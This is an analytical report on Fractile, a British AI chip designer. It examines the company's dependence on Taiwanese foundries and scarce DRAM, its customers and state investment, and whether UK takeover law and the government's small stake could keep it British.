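The state's shares therefore directly support only British chip design. The purchase contracts do more for the first two, because they put hardware into a public machine. Factories abroad will make Fractile's chips, although Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said in the Cabinet Office announcement that the investment would boost Britain's ability to "make the chips" for AI "here at home".

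### From a design in London to a server

Fractile has not named its manufacturers, but its job adverts show that most of them are in Taiwan. In *Staff Foundry Technical Manager*, Fractile seeks an engineer in Taiwan to represent it at its "Taiwan-based foundry partners", and strongly prefers candidates with experience of 7-nanometre processes or finer. TSMC is the only Taiwanese foundry that makes logic chips on such processes, so it is very probably one of the partners.

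The packaging engineer Fractile is advertising for, also in Taiwan, would manage the companies there that make the substrate (the base that carries the chip) and assemble the package. Its *PCBA Product Engineer* would work with Taiwanese manufacturers on the next step, fitting the packages onto circuit boards. The adverts don't show which contracts Fractile has signed, but it is unlikely to seek Mandarin speakers to work on factory floors in Taiwan unless it expects to make the chip there.

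| Step | Country and likely supplier | Confirmed or inferred | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | Britain; Fractile | Confirmed | Shortage of engineers |
| Licensed processor core | Taiwan; Andes Technology | Confirmed for the earlier SRAM design, inferred for the 2027 chip | Loss of the licence |
| Design software | United States; Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA | Inferred | American export controls |
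| Logic chip | Taiwan; TSMC | Country confirmed, company inferred | War, blockade, earthquake, lack of capacity |
| DRAM | South Korea, Taiwan or the United States; maker unknown | Inferred | The memory shortage |
| Bonding DRAM to logic | Taiwan; TSMC or a memory maker | Inferred | Low yield, lack of capacity |
| Packaging and boards | Taiwan; makers unknown | Country confirmed | The same local risks as the logic chip |
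| Servers | Britain for development, probably Asia for volume production | Development confirmed, volume production inferred | Shortages of parts |

Andes Technology (2024) announced the processor licence in October 2024, when Fractile was still building its chip around SRAM. Flaherty reports in *Fractile licenses RISC-V vector processor IP for AI accelerator* that the Andes core would handle work that the in-memory circuits could not, and that its software could adapt when AI models changed. Fractile may have kept the core, switched to another company's or designed its own. The processor supplier is one of the easier ones to change, because several companies sell processors that follow the free RISC-V standard.

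Britain does a substantial part of the work. In August 2026, Fractile was advertising for chip designers in London and test engineers in Bristol. One of the Bristol jobs, *DRAM Product Engineer*, involves finding out why memory chips fail and how to test them, a skill few British companies have needed. But the tests are for "offshore manufacturing", according to the advert.

### Where a foreign government could stop the chip

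The United States could stop Fractile's work as early as the design stage by cutting off its access to chip design software. In May 2025 it ordered the main suppliers to stop selling this software to China, then lifted the order about five weeks later. Siemens EDA belongs to a German company but had to comply because much of its technology is American. Britain is a close ally, so a similar order against it is very unlikely. If one came, Fractile could probably finish the chip it was working on with the software it already had, but it would struggle to design the next one.

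American rules also apply to advanced chips made abroad with American software or factory equipment, even if the chips never pass through the United States. Every leading foundry uses both American software and American equipment. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that a logic chip made on a 16-nanometre process or finer is a restricted AI chip, unless a trusted designer or packaging company shows otherwise. Companies with British headquarters initially counted as trusted.

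These controls are mainly aimed at China, so they should not stop Fractile from supplying a British supercomputer, though they could stop it from selling elsewhere. If ministers wanted to offer British chips to a country that the US government distrusted, they would probably need its permission. The DRAM job advert says the work involves technology subject to "UK, US and other international export control regulations".

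Britain has its own export controls, and sending a design file to a foundry in Taiwan can count as an export. In the AI Hardware Plan, the UK government promised to advise start-ups on licences and to design those licences around chip companies' needs. That would cut delays in British licensing, but ministers can't promise the same for American licences.

Friendly countries sometimes restrict supplies to each other. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan is a far more serious danger because it could halt four or five of the steps in the table at once. It would also halt most of Nvidia's production, and buying from Fractile instead would not protect Britain against it.

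### The memory shortage

A memory shortage is the most likely of these problems to affect Fractile in 2027. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has said that memory prices are up six or seven times and that buyers may not get supply even at those prices (Sean, 2026, *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*). Micron, an American memory maker, has an even higher margin than Nvidia.

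New memory factories will come too late for Fractile's first chips. Micron's first new plant in Idaho should start processing wafers around mid-2027, and a DRAM wafer takes several months to finish. TechInsights' *Fabs Unpacked* forecasts that memory prices will stay high for the rest of the decade.

Suppose memory made up a tenth of the cost of a Fractile server before the shortage. A sixfold rise in the price of memory would then increase the cost of the whole server by half. If the government's contract fixes the server's price, Fractile would have to absorb the increase. With $720 million of new cash, Fractile can afford to lose money on a first order of perhaps £49 million, but its promise of answers at a tenth of today's cost would be much harder to keep.

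### Whether avoiding HBM reduces dependence

Stanciuc presents Fractile's custom DRAM partly as a way round the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nearly all HBM comes from Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and from Micron, and Nvidia buys a huge share of it. Fractile does avoid competing for that supply, because it doesn't need the finished stacks or the packaging lines that place them beside a processor.

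The chip still needs DRAM, however, and the three companies that make most HBM also make most DRAM. Their factories can use much of the same equipment for HBM and ordinary DRAM, so a surge in demand for one reduces the supply of the other. TSMC has traditionally relied on all three for memory wafers, according to FXStreet's *TSMC is trying to fix AI's memory bottleneck* (2026), which describes the smaller Taiwanese maker Winbond as a possible extra source.

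Other Taiwanese companies are also moving into memory for AI:

- Nanya is working with several chip designers on custom memory that bonds a wafer of DRAM to a wafer of logic. TrendForce reports that it will start installing equipment in a new factory in early 2027.
- PieceMakers, which Nanya backs, designs DRAM that bonds directly to a processor. Downing (2026), in *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*, expects its stacked memory to ship in 2027.
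- PSMC has joined Intel and SoftBank, Graphcore's owner, to make a different AI memory, initially in pilot production, according to TrendForce's *PSMC Joins Intel, SoftBank’s ZAM Initiative to Manufacture AI Memory* (2026).

PieceMakers' technology and timing fit Fractile's plans well, but there is no evidence that the two companies work together, and PieceMakers is mainly interested in devices outside data centres. A smaller supplier such as Nanya might suit Fractile, because Fractile's order could matter a lot to Nanya but would be a minor nuisance to Samsung.

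Custom memory probably makes Fractile dependent on one supplier once the design is under way. A custom DRAM chip has to match the logic chip beneath it, contact by contact, and each maker's process is different. Fractile could perhaps choose among half a dozen suppliers at the start, but switching later would require a new memory design, new masks and months of testing. HBM follows an industry standard, so a chip company can test stacks from two or three makers and buy from whichever has stock.

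The queue of buyers for stacked DRAM, now short, may also grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a report by The Information that TSMC had drawn up plans to make 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request. According to Hsiao (2026), in *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia*, TSMC said it was still focused on its foundry business, and industry figures in Taiwan thought it was unlikely to make DRAM on a large scale soon. Fractile therefore can't count on TSMC as a new source of memory, and it may soon have to compete with Nvidia for memory from existing suppliers.

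Avoiding HBM probably helps Fractile get memory in 2027 and 2028. But it does little to reduce Britain's dependence on East Asia, and it may leave Fractile dependent on a single company there.

### Who gets the first chips

Fractile has at least two likely customers for its first production run. Anthropic reportedly plans to buy about $250 million of chips, and the government's order would be worth about $65 million if the three British companies split the contracts equally. If memory or yield problems limited Fractile to $100 million of hardware by early 2028, and it divided that in proportion to the orders, the government would get about $21 million worth, a third of what it had bought. If Fractile filled the government's order first, Anthropic would get only $35 million worth.

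Anthropic would have the stronger commercial claim, since it could place much larger orders later. It also has reason to want new suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing that it relies on a handful of suppliers, mostly East Asian, for chips and memory. Fractile would give Anthropic another chip designer, but not chips made in another region.

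TSMC's own investments may also affect which customers get manufacturing capacity first. Parekh, citing Nikkei Asia, writes that TSMC's board approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI, and that TSMC is setting up a $500 million investment arm for chip start-ups and suppliers. If TSMC owned part of Anthropic, it might be more willing to reserve capacity for Anthropic's suppliers. That could help Fractile, though the extra chips would probably go to Anthropic.

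Ministers have not announced any right to priority delivery, though the unpublished purchase contracts may contain one. A delivery date with penalties for lateness would give Fractile a reason to serve the government first. The order is also small enough that Fractile could fill it without making Anthropic wait long.

A priority clause helped Britain get COVID vaccines. When AstraZeneca fell behind in early 2021, it cut deliveries to the European Union much more than deliveries to Britain. Its chief executive said that under the British contract, vaccine from the British supply chain went to Britain first. The clause worked partly because the factories were in Britain. A similar clause for chips could give Britain first call on Fractile's supply, but it couldn't guarantee that supply because it wouldn't bind Fractile's foundry or memory supplier.

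### The size of British AI computing

The AI Research Resource has about 6,400 processors today, and Nvidia supplied about 85% of them. The government plans to spend more than £1 billion on expanding it, while the AI Hardware Plan counts £28 billion of confirmed private investment in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps data centres get planning permission and electricity. In September 2025 Nvidia said that it and its partners planned to install up to 120,000 of its GPUs in Britain by the end of 2026.

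Nvidia's share of private AI computing in Britain is not public. If Britain resembles the rest of the world, the share is probably between 60% and 90%.

| | Size | Main supplier of processors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource today | About 6,400 processors | Nvidia, with Intel second |
| Planned public expansion | More than £1 billion | Mixed, with £400 million for specialised chips |
| Private data centres in AI Growth Zones | £28 billion | Probably Nvidia |
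| The three British contracts | £146.8 million | Fractile, OLIX and Lumai |

The three contracts together equal about 0.5% of the private investment. If the money were split equally, Fractile's share would be less than 0.2%. The difference in scale is similar for electricity. The first phase of the new public supercomputer will use up to 10 megawatts, while the government's Compute Roadmap of July 2025 estimated that Britain would need at least 6,000 megawatts of data centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030.

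Measuring Fractile's contribution in money and electricity could understate it if the chip is as cheap to run as the company promises. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per processor, including the building work. At that price, £49 million would buy about 1,200 Nvidia processors. If Fractile delivered the same amount of inference for a tenth of the cost, its £49 million of hardware would do the work of about 12,000. That would be a large gain for British researchers, and equal to a tenth of Nvidia's plan for the whole country. But this estimate assumes a cost saving that Fractile has never demonstrated, and it compares a 2028 chip with processors installed in Isambard-AI several years earlier. For a first product, a figure nearer 1,200 seems more likely.

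Public bodies could place bigger orders. The AI Hardware Plan says the National Cloud Infrastructure Programme, a multi-billion-pound scheme for buying cloud services, will give British hardware companies a chance to supply public bodies at scale. It also mentions military uses that need tight national control. Even so, to supply more than a few per cent of Britain's AI computing, Fractile would have to persuade the owners of private data centres to buy its chips. These owners are free to buy from Nvidia, and most already do.

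### Whether owning the design still matters

A successful British designer could help even buyers who never choose its chips, because Nvidia's 75% margin leaves it plenty of room to cut prices for a customer with a credible alternative. If British public bodies spent £1 billion on inference chips over several years and competition cut the price by 10%, they would save £100 million, probably more than the state has invested in Fractile. But a foreign competitor such as AMD or d-Matrix could have the same effect on Nvidia's prices.

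The Netherlands already has an extreme version of the leverage ministers hope for, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. That position also attracts pressure. The United States persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling those machines to China. The plan's more modest aim, for Britain to be a valued partner in its allies' supply chains, is realistic. A chip designer that brings orders to Taiwanese factories and chips to American AI companies gives both countries some reason to keep trade open.

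Skills are the most dependable benefit. Engineers who have taken a chip from initial design to volume production can do it again, at Fractile or at another British company. If Taiwanese factories became unavailable, they could also adapt the design for a Samsung factory in South Korea or an Intel one in the United States, which a country without chip designers could not attempt. The work would take perhaps two years and a lot of money, and Fractile would be competing with Nvidia for the same factories.

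Fractile could also bring Britain useful tax revenue. If it sold $2.1 billion of chips a year at a 25% profit margin, its annual profit would be about £390 million. Corporation tax on that would be £98 million at the normal British rate, although a lower rate for profits from patented inventions could reduce it to about £39 million. Another 500 engineers on £100,000 each would bring in roughly £23 million a year in income tax and national insurance. Many of them would have found other well-paid jobs in Britain, so the gain from their taxes would be smaller.

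None of this makes Britain's chip supply much more secure, and relying on Fractile could make it less secure. Nvidia and Fractile both depend on Taiwan and on scarce memory, but Nvidia has reserved capacity years ahead and can outbid almost anyone. In a shortage, Fractile would probably run out first, so a public machine that depended on its chips might wait longer for expansion or spare parts than one built with GPUs.

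If ministers mainly feared being cut off from foreign chips, they would do better to buy more ordinary GPUs now and install them in public data centres. GPUs already in Bristol or Cambridge will keep working for years even if a foreign government blocks the next delivery. The £49 million that may go to Fractile would buy about 1,200 more at Isambard-AI's price per GPU, and Britain would not have to wait for an unproven design.

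## From 2027: what could keep Fractile British

Ministers also wanted British inventions to become companies, jobs and profits that stay in Britain. Fractile is British by most definitions today. A sale or a few years of hiring abroad could change that, and no published document gives the state a right to prevent either.

### Six tests of a British company

A company can be British in law and employ nobody here, or employ hundreds of people in Bristol for a parent in California.

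| Test | Fractile now | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A British private company | Shareholders exchange their shares for shares in a foreign parent |
| Headquarters | London and Bristol | A decision by the directors |
| Staff | More than 100 in June 2026, with offices in Britain and vacancies in San Francisco and Taipei | Where the company hires next |
| Ownership | Founders, staff and investors from several countries | A new funding round or a sale |
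| Listing | None, because the company is private | A stock market flotation |
| Tax | Within the British system, but with no chip sales to produce a profit | Where the company holds its patents and earns its profits |

Fractile's registration is the weakest sign of whether it will stay British. Companies House's *Company Overview for FRACTILE LTD* shows that the company began in May 2022 as Neu Edge Ltd. In early 2025 its registered office was on a business park in Newbury, a town roughly halfway between its London and Bristol offices.

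American venture firms led both of Fractile's 2026 rounds, but Americans may not own most of the company. Investors in the May round bought about a fifth of it, which the November round diluted to about 18%. Investors in November bought about 10%, so the two rounds together account for roughly 28%, and some of the buyers, such as Balderton and the British state, are not American. Unless investors also bought existing shares, most of Fractile still belongs to its founders, staff and earlier backers.

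The lead investors probably have more influence than their shareholdings alone would give them. Lead investors usually negotiate board seats, and the documents for British venture rounds often require an agreed majority of investors to approve a sale. The founder, Walter Goodwin, would not have enough votes to stop a sale on his own. CompanyTrack's *FRACTILE LTD*, which compiles company filings, lists his holding as 7.2% in August 2025. The two rounds since then would have cut it to about 5%, unless he received more shares.

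Pratty reported that Fractile would spend £100 million in Britain over three years, which is its only promise on staff and sites with a figure attached. That is about 14% of the money it has raised. At £150,000 a year for each employee, it would pay for about 220 people over that time. Fractile announced the figure before it had raised most of its money and may well spend more, but no published contract requires it to.

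Tax will take longest to matter. Fractile can set its early losses against later profits, so it may pay no corporation tax for some years after its first sales. Until then, the Treasury collects tax on the staff's wages and may pay Fractile tax credits for its research. A foreign owner could later move the patents to a subsidiary abroad, where future profits from them would then arise.

### The government's own test

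*Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026) reported in July that The New Contract had found more than a third of the companies Sovereign AI had backed were US-owned. *The UK government bets big on AI* (EMEA Finance, 2026) lists nine companies the fund was supporting that month, not yet including Fractile, so at least four had American owners.

Only three of the nine had sold shares to the fund, while the other six were receiving free computing time. One of the three was Isomorphic Labs, a London drug discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind. The finding may be less damning than it sounds, since a start-up can have an American parent company for its investors' convenience and still do nearly all its work in London. But Darling also says the state attached no conditions and is therefore "helpless" to stop a company relocating or selling itself to a technology giant. That seems right for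 an ordinary commercial move, but it is too strong where national security is at stake, because ministers have separate powers over takeovers.

Ministers do not really dispute this. In the House of Lords on 1 June 2026, a peer asked how the government would keep the headquarters of growing companies in Britain. The minister replied that the aim was to make Britain the best place "to start, to scale and to stay", and pointed to public computing, government purchasing and AI Growth Zones. She mentioned no obligation on the companies. The US International Trade Administration quotes the British government as saying that sovereign AI is "about leverage, not control".

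Sovereign AI's strategy names DeepMind and Arm as standout successes, although Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and SoftBank owns most of Arm. By that standard, selling Fractile to a foreign company would not be a failure if the engineers stayed. The strategy also says that Britain should have the "strategic control" to turn its companies into global leaders, which is hard to reconcile with counting Arm as a success. Ministers have not said whether they would choose a sale or British control if a good foreign offer arrived.

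### What a small shareholder can do

The state probably owns between 0.7% and 2.1% of Fractile. Under British company law, shareholders need 5% of the votes to make the directors call a meeting, so the state could not do this alone. Any shareholder can ask a court for help if the majority treats it unfairly. But a foreign buyer who offers every shareholder the same good price is not treating anyone unfairly, nor is a board that opens an office in California.

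The state would need a contract to have any real power. A shareholder agreement can give a small investor a veto over named decisions, such as selling the company, moving its headquarters or transferring its patents. It can also give the investor regular accounts and forecasts, or the right to send an observer to board meetings. These information rights are common and would let the state hear about a possible sale early, but not stop it.

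Venture agreements also commonly include a "drag-along" clause, which forces small shareholders to sell when enough of the others accept an offer. Suppose Fractile's clause applies once the holders of 65% of the shares agree, and a buyer offers $20 billion. If investors and staff holding 70% of the shares accept, the state would have to sell its shares on the same terms, whatever ministers think of the buyer. Even without such a clause, a bidder that had won over the holders of 90% of the shares could use company law to buy the rest. Buyers like these rules because most want the whole company and would rather not negotiate with dozens of small shareholders.

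Neither Fractile nor the government has announced any special right for the state. Sovereign AI sometimes takes a right of first refusal, but this is only a right to buy more shares and would not prevent a sale. *State capital meets supercomputing*, by the law firm Bristows, said that other national investment funds often ask companies to keep their research and development in the country, but that it was unclear what terms Sovereign AI would seek.

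Ministers would have had a strong reason to mention such a commitment, because their announcement was largely about keeping jobs and wealth in Britain. They didn't mention one, which suggests that Fractile hasn't made one. Outsiders can check part of this, because a British company must file its articles of association (its constitution) at Companies House and drag-along clauses usually appear there, but the shareholder agreement can stay private.

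### The National Security and Investment Act

Ministers' main power to stop a takeover comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022 and applies whether or not the state owns shares. It made buyers notify the government of certain purchases in 17 sensitive sectors. They must do so when their holding rises above 25% or 50% of a company's shares or votes, when it reaches 75%, or when they gain enough votes to pass or block resolutions by themselves. A purchase made without the required approval has no legal effect. The rules set no minimum size, so they cover a start-up with no revenue.

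Officials have 30 working days for a first review. A closer review can take up to another 75 working days, or longer if the buyer agrees. Ministers also have up to five years after a deal to review purchases that buyers don't have to report, including stakes below 25% that give the buyer material influence over a company's policy.

Fractile falls within the "computing hardware" sector, which includes companies that design processors or own the intellectual property in them. In July 2025 the government proposed a separate semiconductor sector that would combine those rules with the chip rules in the "advanced materials" sector. This would make the law easier to follow but change little for Fractile, because both versions cover processor design.

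No new investor in the November round could have crossed the 25% threshold, since the whole round sold only about 10% of the company. A buyer of all of Fractile would have to notify the government. A new American parent company created in a corporate "flip" would, in principle, also have to do so, although ministers have proposed exempting some internal reorganisations. A New York flotation that sold a tenth of the shares to many investors would probably need no approval.

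The government has used the Act against several semiconductor deals, all involving buyers with Chinese or Hong Kong links:

- In August 2022 it stopped a Hong Kong company from buying Pulsic, a Bristol maker of chip design software.
- In November 2022 it ordered Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86% of the Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales. The American company Vishay later bought the factory.
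- In December 2022 it stopped a Shanghai company from buying HiLight Research, which designs chips for optical networks.
- In November 2024 it ordered the Chinese-backed owner of FTDI, a Glasgow chip designer, to sell its 80.2% stake, almost three years after the purchase.

Buyers from friendly countries have had a much easier time. SoftBank got approval to buy Graphcore, and the American chip company Qualcomm completed its $2.4 billion purchase of Alphawave, a London-listed designer, in December 2025. The most likely buyers for Fractile are American, so judging by these cases, ministers would probably let a sale go ahead.

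Ministers could still attach conditions, provided that these deal with a security risk. The government's chip order may help them justify such conditions. If the AI Security Institute came to rely on Fractile's hardware to test dangerous models, ministers could reasonably require a buyer to keep supplying and maintaining it, and perhaps to keep enough engineers in Britain to do the work. A condition that protected 500 jobs in Bristol for their own sake would be much harder to justify.

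### States that got stronger rights

Other governments have bought into chip companies on quite different terms.

| State and company | Stake | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Intel | About 10%, for $8.9 billion | No board seat, but a right to buy more shares at a fixed price if Intel gives up control of its factories |
| Japan, Rapidus | ¥100 billion (about £500 million) | A golden share with a veto over major decisions |
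| France and Italy, STMicroelectronics | About 27.5% between them | Both governments put forward members of the supervisory board |
| Britain, Fractile | Probably 0.7% to 2.1% | None published |

The American stake in Intel is large but mostly passive. According to *Wind of change*, in the newsletter betterthanrandom, the US government converted $8.9 billion of unpaid grants into shares at $20.47 each in August 2025. The shares were later worth almost six times as much. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

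The US government also received a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%. Intel can still sell the factories, but the government could then buy shares below the market price, at the other shareholders' expense. That cost has grown as the share price has risen.

Rapidus, founded in 2022, is trying to make some of the world's most advanced chips at a new factory in Hokkaido. The Japanese government had already promised it more than ¥1.7 trillion in support, far more than private companies had invested. Because the government was paying for most of the factory, Rapidus could hardly refuse it a golden share. STMicroelectronics was formed in 1987 by a merger of French and Italian state-controlled chipmakers, so the two governments never had to negotiate for a stake. Even their joint stake gives them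 only limited control. In 2025 the company's supervisory board rejected a candidate whom Italy had proposed.

A state can also get a veto without buying anything. TLT's *AI sovereignty and the Intel precedent* describes how the White House took a golden share in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. That share lets the president stop US Steel from moving its headquarters or transferring jobs abroad, which is close to what British ministers would want from Fractile. Britain also has golden shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, kept from when they were privatised, which limit foreign control of both.

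In the Rapidus and US Steel cases, the company or its buyer needed something only the state could provide. Fractile did not need the British government's cash in November, so the government had little to bargain with. It might have got more by negotiating the shares and the chip order together, because few other customers would commit to an unfinished chip. A larger investment also helps, because lead investors negotiate the terms and small investors mostly accept them. Travers Smith contrasts Sovereign AI with the Scaleup Europe Fund, a planned €5 billion EU fund that intends to lead rounds with investments of €100 million or more.

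A warrant like the American one might suit Fractile better than a veto. Louis Taylor of the British Business Bank objected to golden shares because they put off later investors. A warrant would worry those investors less because it could not block a sale. It could give the state the right to buy another 2% of Fractile at November's price if the company moved its headquarters or sold itself abroad. In a $20 billion sale, that right would be worth about $260 million. That is 1.3% of the sale price, too little to deter a determined buyer, but it would give taxpayers some compensation for losing the company.

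### Graphcore and Fractile compared

Graphcore ran out of money and sold itself to SoftBank in 2024. Fractile is in a better position on most of the points that mattered then.

| | Graphcore | Fractile |
|---|---|---|
| Market timing | Second chip in 2020, before the boom in language models | First chip due in 2027, during the boom |
| Customers | $2.7 million of sales in 2022 | No sales yet, but a reported $250 million agreement with Anthropic |
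| Capital | About $700 million over eight years | About $980 million, nearly all of it in 2026 |
| Public order | None of any size | Part of £146.8 million of contracts |
| Public stake | None announced | Probably 0.7% to 2.1% |

Fractile's timing is an advantage. Graphcore had to guess what AI models would look like and chose a chip with too little memory for the models that became popular. Fractile knows that customers want to run very large language models, and it changed its memory design while it still could. But more companies are now chasing the same customers, and Nvidia sells a chip specifically for inference.

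Comparing Fractile's customer record with Graphcore's makes Fractile look somewhat better than it should, because no outside customer is known to have tried its chip. Graphcore had working chips, but few buyers ordered them in bulk. A link with a big company is also weaker evidence of demand than it looks. Microsoft invested in Graphcore and offered its chips to cloud customers, but sales still came to almost nothing.

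If Fractile lost money as quickly as Graphcore did in 2022, its $720 million from November would last about three and a half years, until the spring of 2030. That would cover a launch in 2027 and perhaps one corrected version of the chip. Volume production could use up the money faster, especially if Fractile has to pay for memory in advance.

Raising more money also makes a modest sale price worse for employees. If investors have to be paid first, as they were at Graphcore, Fractile's engineers could get nothing for their shares in a $900 million sale, even though most British start-up founders would be pleased with that price.

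### Would the 2026 measures have saved Graphcore?

If everything ministers offered in 2026 had existed in early 2023, when Graphcore was asking for a public order, Sovereign AI might have invested £10 million and the British Business Bank £60 million, the limit per company it announced in 2025. A third of the chip contracts would have added about £49 million. The total of £119 million, then worth about $148 million, would have covered Graphcore's losses for less than nine months at the 2022 rate, even if the chips had cost nothing to make.

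Graphcore might not have received the money. Both public investors normally buy shares alongside private investors and on the same terms, and by 2023 Graphcore was struggling to find private investors. An investment by the state alone would probably have counted as a subsidy, and the Subsidy Control Act limits the subsidies that failing companies can receive. The state's share purchases therefore work best for companies that private investors already want to fund.

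The chip order has a similar difficulty, because an advance market commitment pays only for hardware that meets a standard. A standard based on the large models of 2023 would have shown that Graphcore's chip had too little memory. The chip might have met a standard based on smaller models, but researchers would then have had a machine poorly suited to the models they increasingly wanted to run.

The same measures would have had a better chance in 2019 or 2020. Private investors were still willing to back Graphcore then, so the state could have joined a round on market terms. Researchers using a public computer built with Graphcore's processors would have found out which programs were hard to move from Nvidia's chips while there was still time to fix the software. Independent tests like those the Scaling Inference Lab now offers might have shown the company its memory problem before it settled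 on its next design. Even with a better third chip, Graphcore would have had to raise far more private money in 2022, when investors had become cautious. It would more likely have sold itself later and for a higher price than stayed independent.

Several causes of its decline would have remained. Nvidia would still have spent billions of dollars a year on research, and most programmers would still have used Nvidia's software. Britain would still have had no cloud company large enough to place the orders a chip designer needs to survive. The 2026 measures don't give Britain such a company either, so Fractile's most important customers will almost certainly be American.

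### If Fractile succeeds

Fractile could also pass out of British hands if it succeeds. Venture funds usually aim to return money to their investors within about ten years, so Fractile's backers will probably want to sell or float the company by the mid-2030s.

A flotation would probably happen in New York, where investors know chip companies well and where Cerebras, another designer of inference chips, listed its shares. To attract companies to London, the government has exempted newly listed ones from the tax on share purchases for three years, but that saving is small compared with the gain from a higher valuation. A New York listing would not require Fractile to move anybody, and Arm, which is listed there, still has its headquarters in Cambridge. But over time it could give a successful foreign company a reason to become American, because the S&P 500, the share index that many American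 funds follow, admits only companies that its managers class as American.

The state's stake would give it a financial interest in approving a sale. A 1% stake that cost £52 million in November would be worth about £150 million if Fractile sold for $20 billion and issued no more shares before then. Ministers who opposed the sale would be arguing against a profit that their own fund, Sovereign AI, had promised. Michael Gaffney, a spokesperson for the fund, told EMEA Finance that it wanted to make a return for the Exchequer, "and it will".

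Nvidia would find it difficult to buy Fractile outright. It gave up its attempt to buy Arm in February 2022 after competition regulators in several countries objected. But in its $20 billion deal with Groq in December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and other senior staff instead of buying the company, which continued as a separate business.

A similar deal with Fractile would leave the state holding shares in a British company whose best engineers worked for Nvidia. The National Security and Investment Act covers licences, and in July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor design to a Chinese company. But buyers don't have to report such deals in advance, and the Act doesn't let ministers decide where engineers work.

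A foreign buyer might keep Fractile's Bristol office open. Google has kept DeepMind in London for more than a decade and expanded it greatly, because the people it wanted were there. A buyer that mainly wants a finished chip design has less reason to keep the office. A buyer would therefore be more likely to keep Fractile's British jobs if the engineers were already working on the next chip and were hard to replace.

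Fractile could also become less British without being sold. It could keep its head office in London and hire its next 500 engineers in San Francisco and Taipei, near its customers and manufacturers. Shareholders would not vote on that decision, and ministers could not review it. The government could in theory tie part of its payment for the chips to jobs in Britain, which would give it more influence over hiring than its shares do, but international rules on public purchasing restrict such conditions. The government has not said whether the 450 jobs it announced with the contracts are an obligation or a forecast.
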